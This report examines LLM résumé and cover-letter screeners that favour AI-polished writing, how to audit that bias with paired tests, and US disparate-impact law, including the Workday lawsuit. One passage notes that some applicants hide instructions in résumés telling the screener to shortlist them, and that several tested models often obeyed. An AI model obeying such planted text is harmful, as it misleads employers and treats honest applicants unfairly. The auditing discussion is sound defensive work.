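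Suppose two web developers apply to build an online shop. One has built several but describes them in confusing English, and the other has built none. Correcting the first developer's English helps the employer find the better candidate. But if both have a chatbot write a tailored letter, the employer can no longer tell from the letters who read the job post carefully. The employer can still compare their past work, provided the chatbot hasn't invented any.

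An AI writing tool changes what employers can infer from a typical letter only when many applicants use it. *Signaling in the Age of AI* found that, on Freelancer.com, the tool improved tailoring most for workers who had previously tailored least. This narrows an unfair gap if those workers were capable but struggled to write, but if they had little interest in the job, it hides that from employers who wanted to know.

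SUFE's *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market* (2026), a university newsletter, describes an experiment in which recruiters from large Dutch companies judged letters written by jobseekers with and without ChatGPT. ChatGPT improved the letters, mostly in their generic passages, but didn't improve the writers' chances of getting a job. The recruiters cared more about personal motivation and clarity.

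In the cover-letter experiment by Pagan and colleagues, almost every AI model wrote in simpler, more readable language for candidates whose CVs matched the job well than for those with a weaker match. An employer who took complicated language as a sign of quality could therefore favor the weaker candidates.

Human employers on Freelancer.com changed their behavior within a month of the AI tool's launch. A screening model may keep favoring letters that no longer predict good work unless someone retrains it or changes its instructions.

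### Which jobs give a reason to reward good writing

*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful way to decide whether polished writing should count. It divides everything about an applicant into what is relevant to a particular job and what is not. A valid screener prefers an applicant who has all of another's relevant qualifications and at least one more, and it treats applicants with identical relevant qualifications as equal. Whether writing is a relevant qualification depends on the job, and the law can require an employer to show that a criterion is job-related.

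Some jobs require people to write well without help. An emergency call handler, for example, has to type clear notes while the caller is still talking. But an application written at home is poor evidence that someone can write well unaided. A short supervised test would be better, and it would not penalize applicants who lack AI at home.

In other jobs, such as writing marketing emails, people may use AI every day, so an application written with AI is a small sample of the work. *Signaling in the Age of AI* offers some evidence that skill still matters. When the same worker spent one standard deviation longer editing an AI draft, the chance of a job offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, or about two-thirds of the average offer rate for AI-assisted applications. Workers who had written more tailored letters before the AI tool arrived also spent more time editing.

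Editing may not have caused the offers, because workers may edit more carefully when a job suits them. An employer hiring for editing skill should give every candidate the same tool. Otherwise, someone who would do well with the company's software could lose to someone who has better software at home.

Writing matters little in a forklift driver's job. An application letter can still be informative for jobs that don't involve much writing. On Freelancer.com, tailored proposals for coding jobs predicted good work, but they were useful as evidence of effort, which AI has made much harder to see. An employer may still need clear writing to understand what an applicant has done, but polish beyond that gives it little reason to prefer one driver to another.

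### What would show that polish predicts performance

A good test would compare the polish of applicants' writing with how well they later do the job. Recruiters' opinions aren't enough, because recruiters may share the screener's mistaken preference. Castleman and colleagues raise a similar problem with judging screeners by their agreement with human ratings or past hiring decisions. They instead construct résumés in which one candidate clearly has more of the listed qualifications. This can show whether a screener follows the job description, but not whether a quality such as polish leads to better work.

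An employer could estimate an equation like this one:

performance = β·polish + γ·facts + δ·tool + error

Polish would be a score for wording alone, separate from tailoring. The facts would include experience and qualifications, and the tool variable would record whether the applicant used AI and which model. A positive β would mean that polish predicts performance among applicants with the same facts and the same tool. If polish predicted performance only when the equation left out the tool, it would only be a proxy for access to software, and perhaps for the education or income that goes with it.

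The employer would also have to hire some people with plain applications and some with polished ones. If it hired only people with polished applications, it would never learn how the others would have done. The fairest method would be to draw lots among everyone who met the basic requirements. Supervisors should then rate the work without having seen the applications.

An employer would need to study about 780 hires in similar jobs to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1 between the polish of an application and job performance. Few employers hire that many people for one role, but a large freelance site handles that many hires and already collects ratings of freelancers' work. The site would have to repeat the study for different kinds of job and use recent applications, because a link that held before ChatGPT may not hold now.

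## How to test a screener for a penalty on unassisted writing

A gatekeeper can measure the penalty by running its screener on two versions of each application, the applicant's original and a chatbot's rewording, and counting how many applicants pass with only one of them. Ordinary hiring records can't reveal the penalty, because they don't show who used AI. Bias audits that compare men with women, or one ethnic group with another, will usually miss it too.

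### Preparing the applications

The test needs real applications that people wrote without AI. The simplest source is the employer's own files from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The screening model has probably not trained on these private files, whereas Castleman and colleagues warn that a model may do unusually well on public résumés that were in its training data. Old applications describe skills from their time, so the tester should pair each one with the job advertisement the applicant was answering.

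The alternative is to pay people to write new applications under supervision, which costs more but covers current jobs. A less reliable method is to run an AI detector on recent applications and keep the ones it classifies as human-written. The detector would miss some AI-written applications, and counting those as unassisted would make the penalty look smaller than it is.

Recent applications also need a check for hidden instructions, since some applicants now put text in their résumés telling the screener to shortlist them. Three of the four models that Roy and colleagues tested often followed such instructions when they had no protection against them. A chatbot asked to reword the résumé might delete the instruction, and the unassisted version could then win for a reason unrelated to its prose.

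The tester then asks a free chatbot and a paid one, in the same words, to improve each application's wording, keep every claim, add nothing and stay close to the original length. Comparing the unassisted version with the free chatbot's version shows what people lose by writing without AI, and comparing the two chatbot versions shows what a paid subscription adds. It also helps to include a version edited by a person, which would show whether the screener rewards good writing from any source or only the style of chatbots, and an exact copy of the original, which would show how much scores vary for identical text.

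### Checking that only the wording changed

Someone has to compare the versions claim by claim. Invented qualifications are easy to spot, but exaggerations are more common and harder to judge. If the warehouse worker "taught the new people to drive the forklift" and the chatbot writes that he "led the forklift training program", it has given him a more senior role than he described. The checker should also look for facts the chatbot left out, which would make the AI version look weaker than it should.

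Castleman's team reviewed 80 of their machine-written résumé pairs by hand, including 26 that differed only in wording and demographic cues, and removed four for minor errors. At the same rate, a test with 400 pairs would contain about 20 faulty ones. Checking all 400 is tedious but feasible. An employer that can check only a sample should at least report the error rate.

In its test of two commercial platforms, Privacy International had ChatGPT write a CV from the job description and submitted it unedited. This "Jargon CV" echoed the advertisement but lacked the names of employers and universities that appeared in the human-written CV. The comparison shows how an unedited AI application fares against a human-written one, which employers should want to know. It can't show how much of the difference came from polish, because the facts and the match to the advertisement also changed.

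### Using the screener as the employer uses it

The test should use the employer's actual prompt, job description and selection rule, because changing any of these can change the result even if the underlying model is the same. An employer that buys its screener from a vendor may not be able to see the prompt, but it can still submit test applications. Outsiders can sometimes submit them too. According to its *Technical Annex* (2026), Privacy International signed up for free employer trials of Manatal and Talenteria and created ten identical listings for each of two jobs.

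The result can also depend on whether the screener gives a score or a yes-or-no decision. For one software job, Roy's team removed three required qualifications from a résumé, and the average score from the model MiniMax-M3 fell from 72.0 to 59.5. When they asked the same model for a yes-or-no decision, it shortlisted both versions every time. An employer that uses yes-or-no decisions could therefore find a clear effect on scores that never keeps anyone from getting an interview.

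Those scores also help a tester judge the size of a writing penalty. Removing three required qualifications lowered a résumé's score by about 12.5 points, or roughly four points each. If rewording the same résumé raised its score by three points, polish would count almost as much as a required qualification with that screener. A tester can make this comparison by adding a few versions of the résumé with a qualification removed.

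The screener should judge the applications once with the whole file and once with only the text that changed. Testing the text alone shows the preference most clearly, while testing the whole file is closer to what happens to applicants. In the cover-letter experiment by Pagan and colleagues, an employer that tested only letters would have rejected the screener least affected by the applicant's tool when the CV was included. Each screener ranked letters from eleven writing models for each candidate, and its score was the sum of how far each model's average rank was from the middle. A screener with no favorites would score near zero. With the letter alone, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest score of the nine screeners, 11.2. With the CV added, it had the lowest, 6.3, while DeepSeek V3.2's score rose from 10.7 to 14.9, the highest in that condition.

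### Order and chance

If the screener compares two applications at a time, it should judge every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. All four of Roy's screeners chose the stronger résumé more often when it came second. The difference was 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the screeners ranked four candidates, the strongest was also most likely to win if it came last.

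Screeners may favor either the earlier or the later application, so testers can't correct for order effects by assuming that they always favor the later one. In the product, abstract and film comparisons re-analyzed in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, one run chose the first text 92% of the time and another only 11% of the time. The share of items in which order decided the winner ranged from 8% to 84%, with a median of 40%.

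*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) examines both position and gender in comparisons of CVs. Roy and colleagues also cite a 2026 audit of hiring, lending and medical triage in which ties and order preferences were about as large as the demographic effects under study.

Roy's team tested all 24 possible orders of four candidates. Ten candidates have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so a tester with a longer list has to sample orders at random. In each order, the tester should put every version of an application in the same position among the same competitors, so that only the version changes.

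A screener that scores applications separately has no order to reverse, but its scores can still vary, even for the same CV. Privacy International gave ten test candidates the same CV and had each apply to one of a set of identical listings, then had all ten apply to a single listing. On Talenteria, the scores varied enough to make the difference between an interview and a rejection. Talenteria (2026) replied that AI evaluation may involve some variability and that qualified people may also weigh the same CV differently. The comparison with people is fair, but a tester with only one score for each version still can't tell whether the wording caused the difference.

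The remedy is to run every version several times. Pagan's team used four runs and Roy's used twenty, even though Roy's team had set the models to their least random mode. The tester should apply the pass mark to each run before averaging. If an applicant's score varies evenly around a pass mark of 70, they have about a 50% chance of passing when the employer scores the application only once. Averaging the scores first would make that applicant look certain to pass or certain to fail.

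### A worked example

Suppose an employer has 400 unassisted applications and an AI-reworded version of each. The screener chooses between the two versions of each application twice, once in each order, making 800 choices.

| Result | Pairs | Choices won by the AI version |
|---|---|---|
| AI version wins in both orders | 220 | 440 |
| Unassisted version wins in both orders | 60 | 0 |
| Winner changes with the order | 120 | 120 |
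| Total | 400 | 560 |

The AI version wins 560 of the 800 choices, or 70%. If the tester leaves out the 120 pairs in which the order decided the winner, the AI version wins 220 of the remaining 280 pairs, or 78.6%.

A sign test shows whether chance could explain this. If the screener had no preference, each of the 280 content-decided pairs would be like a coin toss, and the AI version would win about 140 of them. The test compares the difference in wins with the variation that coin tosses would produce:

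*z* = (220 − 60) / √(220 + 60) = 160 / 16.7 ≈ 9.6

A value above about 2 would be hard to attribute to chance, so 9.6 is overwhelming evidence that this screener prefers the AI versions of these applications.

The raw share is the AI version's chance of winning if the employer shows the screener the pair once, in a random order. The content-decided share measures how consistently the screener favors AI text when the order doesn't decide the result. It excludes the pairs where the screener's preference was probably weakest, so 78.6% exaggerates the preference across all 400 pairs. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, dropping the order-decided items moved results by an average of 14.5 percentage points and by as much as 42.

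Some of the 120 pairs may reflect chance rather than position. A screener that chose at random would also switch versions half the time when the order was swapped. The tester can tell the two apart by checking which position won. If 110 of the 120 went to whichever application came second, the screener has a position bias. If about 60 went to each position, its choices are probably just unstable, and more runs are needed.

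The two choices in a pair involve the same texts, so they aren't independent, and it would be a mistake to calculate the test from all 800 choices, which would give a *z* of about 11.3. In a test with several writing and screening models, grouping the choices about each item may not be enough either. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Žatuchin found only weak evidence that models prefer their own text (*p* = 0.14) once he allowed for the extra variation between combinations of writer and screener. Grouping by item alone had made the preference look statistically clear (*z* = 3.9).

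The tester should also report how often the screener failed to give a usable answer. In one comparison of film summaries, three runs had 22, 94 and 142 invalid choices, and the share won by the AI text was 54%, 66% and 70%, respectively.

### From wins to interviews

The 70% and 78.6% figures are not differences in selection rates, because each pair compares two versions of the same applicant, while real applicants compete against people with different records. A win also doesn't show how strongly the screener preferred one version.

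To measure the effect on interviews, the employer has to score each version separately and apply its real pass mark. Suppose the same 400 applicants produce these results:

| | Unassisted version passes | Unassisted version fails |
|---|---|---|
| AI version passes | 90 | 30 |
| AI version fails | 12 | 268 |

The screener passes 120 applicants (30%) with the AI versions and 102 (25.5%) with the unassisted versions. The penalty is 4.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 1.4 to 7.6. Most applicants get the same result either way, because their records put them well above or well below the pass mark. Twelve people would lose an interview by using AI, which may be partly due to random variation in the scores.

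VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes a similar conversion for demographic bias. The researchers scored about 361,000 fictitious résumés, and about 35% reached 80 out of 100. Score gaps between demographic groups changed the chance of reaching 80 by 1.4 to 1.7 percentage points. These figures come from an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the method works with any score and pass mark.

The calculation is different for an employer with a fixed number of interviews. The employer should build pools in which some applicants have AI versions and the rest have unassisted ones, let the screener fill the interview places, and repeat this with different people in each group. How much each unassisted applicant loses depends on the share of AI users in the pool. If only 20 of 400 applicants use AI, each of the other 380 loses very little, but if 380 use it, the remaining 20 bear almost the whole penalty because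 nearly all their competitors have the advantage.

Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. In the example above, the unassisted selection rate is 85% of the AI rate, but the 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 76% to 95%. US regulators often treat a ratio below 80% as a warning sign, and this test can't show whether the true ratio is above or below that threshold. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two scenarios in which the same ratio averages 0.85. The chance of it falling below 0.80 was over 60% greater in the scenario with more variation.

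Wilson's team reviewed fairness evaluations of hiring tools and found that 75% of the results had no estimate of variability. Only one of 21 common metrics could express uncertainty as a probability.

### Whether the preference is deserved

When two versions of an application state the same facts, a paired test shows whether wording changes the result. That test is enough if the employer considers wording irrelevant to the job, because any consistent difference in results is then an error. An employer that wants to reward some polish also has to judge how much of the difference is justified.

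One approach is to control for measured features of the text, as Xu, Li and Jiang did. This takes few resources and works on thousands of applications, but it can overstate the penalty if those features miss aspects of quality, or hide it if they include parts of the AI style.

Pagan's letters illustrate how such a control could hide the penalty. Software that rates the emotional tone of text from −1 to 1 gave letters by all eleven models an average of about 0.996. If unassisted letters scored much lower, tone alone would nearly separate them from the AI letters. A regression that controlled for tone would then compare AI letters with the few unassisted letters that were similarly positive, and would provide little evidence about the rest.

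Human judges can consider things that software can't measure, such as whether a paragraph is convincing. They should be experienced recruiters, answer the same question as the screener, and not know who wrote what. Each recruiter should judge only one version of each applicant, or the second judgment will depend on the first. They also shouldn't see the screener's scores, since Roy and colleagues cite experimental evidence that biased AI recommendations change the decisions of the people who review them.

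Suppose recruiters prefer the AI version 60% of the time and the screener prefers it 70% of the time. The ten-point gap could understate the screener's bias if the recruiters also favor polish over substance, or overstate it if they mark down writing that sounds like AI. Even on qualifications, which should be easier to judge, the 15 specialists who reviewed Roy's résumés agreed with the intended order only 81% of the time on average.

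Later job performance is the most relevant evidence for an employer, but it can't show which of two versions of an application deserved the higher score, because both describe the same person. It can only show whether people who write more polished applications tend to be better workers, and the employer observes it only for people it hired.

That last limitation can reverse the result. If the screener gives polished applications a five-point bonus and passes anyone who reaches 70, applicants with plain prose need a record worth 70 points, while those with polished prose need only 65. Among the people hired, the plain writers will tend to have stronger records and may do better work, even if polish and ability are unrelated among all applicants. A researcher who looked only at employees could conclude that plain writing predicts good performance.

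For most employers, recruiters' judgments are the most practical of these controls, as long as the employer doesn't treat them as the truth. Text measurements are more useful for showing which features the screener rewards. Performance data can help an employer decide whether polish should count at all, but they take too long to collect for routine checks.

### When an average hides the penalty

An employer that recruits for several kinds of job should look at the results for each one separately. If the AI version raises the pass rate by five points for accountants and lowers it by five for copywriters, a test with equal numbers of both will show an average effect of zero.

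*Automating inequality?*, published in *PNAS* in November 2026, used six language models to write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, with the applicant's gender assigned at random, and then had models evaluate them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the average difference in screening scores between men and women was close to zero, but women were at a disadvantage in some male-dominated occupations and had an advantage in some female-dominated ones.

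In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, recommends auditing AI hiring systems one occupation at a time. He said two effects cancel out, which could explain why earlier studies of gender bias disagreed. In the most segregated occupations, the difference was only about 2.7% of the score. But in occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass the first screening.

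After the study's researchers removed direct references to gender, a classifier could still identify the assigned gender from the AI-written text 81% of the time. A chatbot given an applicant's name might therefore change the content as well as the polish, for example by emphasizing different strengths for a woman. Anyone preparing a paired test should remove names before asking for the rewrite and put them back afterward, or report the results for men and women separately. Bot Mutiny also reports that supplying more specific details about education and experience reduced some of the effects on the text.

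Instructions to the screener also had unexpected effects. Carrasco Farré said that asking the models to be neutral had almost no effect, while asking them to favor women changed scores by more than 20%. An employer that edits the prompt to fix a problem should therefore repeat the whole test, including the breakdown by occupation.

Testing each occupation separately takes a lot of applications. If wording changes the result for about one applicant in ten, as in the example above, an employer would need about 900 applicants per occupation to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point penalty. Large employers may have that many, and smaller ones could pool their tests through a vendor if they used the same prompt and a similar pass mark.

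Averages can also hide erratic treatment of individuals. Roy and colleagues found no significant overall difference in scores when they compared surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes in India with other surnames. Yet one model scored the same weakened IT résumé at 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under the name Pooja Duraisamy. In other cases, the difference went the opposite way. A tester should therefore report both the average change and how many applicants' results changed in each direction.

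### Why hiring records and demographic audits miss it

Employers keep records of who applied, how they scored and who was hired, but they usually don't know which applicants wrote with AI. They would need to know this to find the penalty by comparing the selection rates of applicants who used AI and those who didn't. Asking applicants might help, but those who suspect the answer could count against them have a reason to lie.

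Using an AI detector to sort applicants would distort the measured gap in selection rates. Suppose 500 applicants use AI and 28% of them are selected, while another 500 don't use it and 20% are selected. If the detector flags 60% of the AI users and wrongly flags 10% of the others, the selection rate would be about 27% among flagged applicants and 22% among the rest. The eight-point gap would look like one of about four points. The distortion could be worse if skilled AI users both evade the detector and write the most successful applications.

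Even perfect information about the tools would not rule out other differences between people who use AI and people who don't. The paired test avoids this problem because the same person appears in both groups.

One of the most common types of bias audit, in which an auditor sends identical résumés under different names, cannot detect a preference for AI writing. The prose is the same in both résumés, so the preference raises or lowers both scores equally. Roy's team found little or no average name-related bias in four models that were strongly affected by the order of the résumés, so a screener can pass a name test and still respond to something irrelevant.

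Another type of audit compares the selection rates of demographic groups, but it can understate the penalty. Suppose 60% of male applicants and 40% of female applicants use AI, and the selection rates are again 28% with AI and 20% without. Then 24.8% of the men and 23.2% of the women would pass. The women's rate is 94% of the men's, so the difference looks minor, but the rate for people without AI is only 71% of the rate for AI users.

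An auditor could test for name bias and a penalty on plain writing together by making four copies of each application, pairing each of two names with each of two versions of the text. The results would show the effect of the name, the effect of the wording, and whether plain writing hurts one group more than the other.

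## When the law treats the penalty as discrimination

In the United States, an employer may generally mark down plain writing. The penalty becomes unlawful discrimination only if it falls more heavily on a group that the law protects and the employer can't justify it. Federal law does not treat poor people or people without an AI writing tool as protected groups, so a claim has to be based on another trait, such as race, sex, national origin, age or disability. Such a claim is hard to win because the average for a protected group can hide a large penalty on the members who lack a tool.

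No court appears to have decided such a case. The best guides are the statutes, agency documents, and cases about other hiring practices.

### How a disparate-impact claim works

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court applied it to a company that required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately held back Black workers, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that the company could be liable without it. Under this doctrine, called disparate impact, a neutral practice can be unlawful because it burdens a protected group without sufficient justification.

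The Court made such claims harder to win in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), a case about an Alaskan salmon cannery. Congress reversed part of that decision in 1991 and wrote the test into Title VII. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that is hostile to the doctrine, sets out the current test. It comes down to four questions:

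1. Has the applicant identified a particular employment practice?
2. Has the applicant shown that this practice causes a disparity for a protected group?
3. If so, can the employer show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity"?
4. If it can, has the applicant shown that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative that would cause less of a disparity?

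When a screener penalizes unassisted writing, the challenged practice could be the use of the screener or, more narrowly, the higher scores it gives polished writing. A language model produces its score in one step, so an applicant may be unable to separate the effect of polish from everything else. Title VII lets applicants challenge a whole decision process if its elements can't be separated.

Applicants can also challenge one stage of hiring even if the final results look fair. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the state had promoted a higher share of Black candidates than white ones, but the Supreme Court still let Black candidates challenge a written test that had eliminated them at the start. An employer therefore can't defend a biased screener by having interviewers balance the numbers later.

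To answer the second question, the applicant has to show that the screener rewards AI-written text, which a paired test can do, and that the protected group uses AI less. The employer could still reply that anyone can open a free chatbot, and it would have some precedent. In *Garcia v. Spun Steak* (1993), a federal appeals court rejected a challenge by bilingual workers to an English-only rule, partly because they could easily follow it. The reply is less convincing if applicants didn't know that a machine would read their letters, and it fails if the employer had told them not to use AI.

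An employer hiring a press officer should find the third question fairly easy to answer, but one hiring a forklift driver would have more trouble, since there is little evidence that polished writing by itself predicts performance. On the fourth question, an applicant could point to a screener that is less sensitive to wording, since those Pagan and colleagues tested differed widely in how strongly they favored particular writing tools. The applicant would still have to show that the alternative identifies good workers equally well.

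### Which protected group?

Age is the protected characteristic that best fits the facts, since older adults are much less likely to use chatbots. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) protects workers aged 40 and over, and the Supreme Court held in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005) that it allows disparate-impact claims.

But claims under the ADEA are harder to win than claims under Title VII. An employer can defend itself by showing it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than showing business necessity. Courts also disagree about whether job applicants can bring these claims. According to HR Dive, two federal appeals courts have held that they can't, while a federal district court in California ruled in 2017 that they can. An older job seeker's chances could therefore depend on where they sue.

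Under disability law, an applicant has the advantage of not needing group statistics. The Americans with Disabilities Act bars selection criteria that screen out, or tend to screen out, an individual with a disability, unless the criteria are job-related and consistent with business necessity. Someone with dyslexia who lost a warehouse job because of an awkwardly worded letter could sue over their own rejection. They would have to show that dyslexia affected the wording and that the wording affected the score, but few rejected applicants ever see their score. Applicants with dyslexia could also ask beforehand for an accommodation, such as applying by phone.

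Job applicants who learned English as a second language might be able to bring a claim based on national origin without mentioning AI tools. The experiments with loan applications and exam essays suggest that some models mark down English that sounds non-native. If a screener does this, applicants could challenge it directly. A claim that they lack AI tools would be harder to support. In the public policy program that Isley and colleagues studied, international applicants submitted AI-written essays more often than domestic ones did, so a screener that rewarded AI writing might have helped them.

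Race and sex claims depend on how much AI use differs between groups of actual applicants, and that gap has to be surprisingly large.

### How averages hide the penalty

In 1978, four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Agencies calculate an impact ratio by dividing a group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often. Under the four-fifths guideline, they generally treat a ratio below 80% as evidence of adverse impact.

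Suppose an employer selects 24% of applicants who use an AI writing tool and 15% of equally qualified applicants who don't. If *u* is the share of a group that uses a tool, the group's selection rate is

24% × *u* + 15% × (1 − *u*) = 15% + 9% × *u*

The table compares two groups of applicants who differ only in how many of them use a tool.

| | Smaller gap in tool use | Larger gap in tool use |
|---|---|---|
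| Group A: share using a tool | 70% | 90% |
| Group B: share using a tool | 50% | 30% |
| Group A: selection rate | 21.3% | 23.1% |
| Group B: selection rate | 19.5% | 17.7% |
| Impact ratio | 0.92 | 0.77 |

The employer passes the four-fifths guideline in the first case and fails it in the second. In both cases, though, the screener selects people without a tool at 63% of the rate for tool users, far below four-fifths. No one calculates that ratio because neither is a protected group.

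Group B's selection rate falls below four-fifths of group A's only if

*u*(B) < 0.8 × *u*(A) − 0.33

If 70% of group A use a tool, the employer fails only if fewer than 23% of group B use one. If everyone in group A uses one, that threshold rises to 47%. If fewer than about 42% of group A use one, the employer passes even if nobody in group B does.

Real gaps in AI use are probably too small to push the ratio below four-fifths. If applicants used AI tools at the rates Pew found for chatbot use among adults, the selection rates in this example would be 20.9% for people under 30 and 18.8% for those aged 50 to 64, a ratio of 0.90. For people aged 65 and over, the ratio would still be 0.82. The Uniform Guidelines don't apply to age claims, but the calculation shows how much averaging weakens the evidence. Pew's figures cover any chatbot use, so the gaps among people writing applications could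 be smaller or larger.

The guideline is a rule of thumb, and an employer that passes it isn't necessarily safe, because courts also consider whether a difference could be due to chance. With about 4,000 applicants in each group, the gap between 21.3% and 19.5% would be two standard errors, which courts often accept as statistically significant. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a federal appeals court found a disparate impact in a drug test that nearly all Black and white police officers had passed, because the small difference in pass rates was statistically significant.

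A penalty like this is easier to prove against a widely used screening product than against a single employer. One employer may never have 4,000 applicants from each group for similar jobs, but a vendor that screens for thousands of employers easily could.

### Federal agencies have stopped bringing these cases

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against disparate-impact liability. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) says the order directs all agencies to make enforcing such rules a low priority and to reassess their pending cases. According to the National Association of Realtors, the order also directs the attorney general to consider whether federal authority overrides state laws.

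The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, then ended investigations based on disparate impact. Epstein Becker Green, a law firm that advises employers, reports that the commission's only Democratic appointee, Kalpana Kotagal, objected to the new enforcement plan because AI hiring tools can contain "inherent biases". The EEOC has also deleted its guidance on how to check such tools for adverse impact.

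In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel told the EEOC that its existing interpretation of Title VII was unconstitutional because it pressured employers to make decisions based on race. The opinion keeps disparate impact only as a way of detecting likely intentional discrimination. It would make a claim about polish much harder in three ways:

- The employer would only have to show that the practice was a rational or helpful way of serving a valid business purpose. Wanting clear writing would probably satisfy that for almost any job, without evidence that it predicts performance.
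- The applicant would have to show, from the start of the lawsuit, that the screener itself caused the disparity. The employer could blame differences in AI use that it did nothing to create.
- Any alternative would have to serve the employer's purpose just as well, taking cost into account. If its effectiveness or cost were reasonably debatable, the employer would win.

The opinion does not bind courts. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) advises that employers can still be liable under Title VII, and predicts that employers will borrow the Justice Department's arguments in future cases. A lawyer quoted by SHRM said that the opinion does not change the statute or the regulations, and that private plaintiffs can still sue. Plaintiffs must first file a charge with the EEOC, but they can go to court even if the commission declines to act.

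Some opponents go further. An article published by the Federalist Society argues that Title VII has never contained language imposing disparate-impact liability, even after the 1991 amendments. That argument is hard to make in a lower court because those amendments spell out how a plaintiff proves a disparate impact. On the other side, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump’s Executive Order* says that the order fundamentally misunderstands the law.

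The opinion also affects how an employer should explain a change to its screener. It relies on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better, and the Supreme Court held that this was discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel adds that even a neutral change is discriminatory if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. An employer that makes its screener less sensitive to polish would therefore be safer if it did so because polish is irrelevant to the job, and applied the change to everyone. Raising the scores of one ethnic group would be much riskier.

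The EEOC may soon remove the Uniform Guidelines from its rules. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the commission planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 rescinding their interpretive parts, effective in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The federal personnel office has already removed references to the Guidelines from its own regulations; NT Lakis dates the change to July 31.

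Rescinding the Guidelines would not end an employer's liability, because the statute itself sets the test. It could leave employers worse off in court. The Guidelines describe accepted ways of showing that a selection method is valid, for example by correlating its scores with later job performance. According to the National Law Review, employers would lose that guidance while applicants and state agencies could still challenge them. Courts may continue to apply the same principles, because those principles come from decades of testing practice.

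A separate proposal would end the Guidelines' requirement to keep records that allow analysis by race, sex and ethnicity. For this penalty, that could matter more than the better-known proposal to stop collecting companies' annual workforce statistics, which the EEOC voted 2–1 for in July 2026 (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). Those statistics describe people who already have jobs, but an applicant needs to know whom the screener rejected.

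### The case against Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. In *Mobley v. Workday*, he sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. The case could decide whether applicants can bring any kind of disparate-impact claim against the company that makes the screening software, though it isn't about AI-written applications.

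The court has accepted that Workday can be an employer's "agent". Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that employers had plausibly delegated to Workday their traditional work of rejecting and advancing candidates. The court refused to treat the company as an employment agency because nothing showed that it recruited people.

In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants so they could join the age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the EEOC had supported Mobley earlier in the case, citing the AI guidance it later deleted. Fisher Phillips, which represents employers, concluded that courts may treat a screening system as a "unified policy" even when different employers use it differently. Treating it that way would help applicants identify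 a particular practice and bring together enough people for a small disparity to be statistically clear.

In June 2026 Lin also let claims under California law go forward because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. Duane Morris, another firm that defends employers, stresses that this was not a ruling on the merits.

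On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to stop applicants from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which quotes the court filings, reports that more than 15,000 people have joined the age claim and that the proposed classes for race, sex, age and disability could include millions. Workday argues that it made none of the hiring decisions and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people who joined. It also says two different companies built the three features at issue, and each customer switches them on and configures them.

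Those arguments would matter even more in a case about polish. An applicant would have to show that the software analyzed their prose, that it favored AI-written text, and that the employer's settings let this affect the result. One of the three features compares a résumé with the job posting. Using a chatbot to tailor a résumé to the posting might raise that score, but no one has publicly tested whether it does. The hearing is set for March 9, 2027, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). If the court breaks up the group, each applicant would have to sue alone, and few could afford the experts needed to test a screener.

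### Borrowers have lost a federal rule

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act comes closer to protecting poor people than Title VII does. It bars lenders from discriminating against applicants because their income comes from a public assistance program, as well as because of race, sex, age and other traits.

A hardship letter that scores badly for its plain wording is a different case because the lender's criterion is neutral. The regulation under the Act recognized an "effects test", the credit version of disparate impact, until the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed it in a rule that took effect on July 21, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reported that the bureau would no longer use statistical analysis of unintended bias under the Act. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity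 Act Protections in Regulation B* says the rule guts the bureau's enforcement of fair lending.

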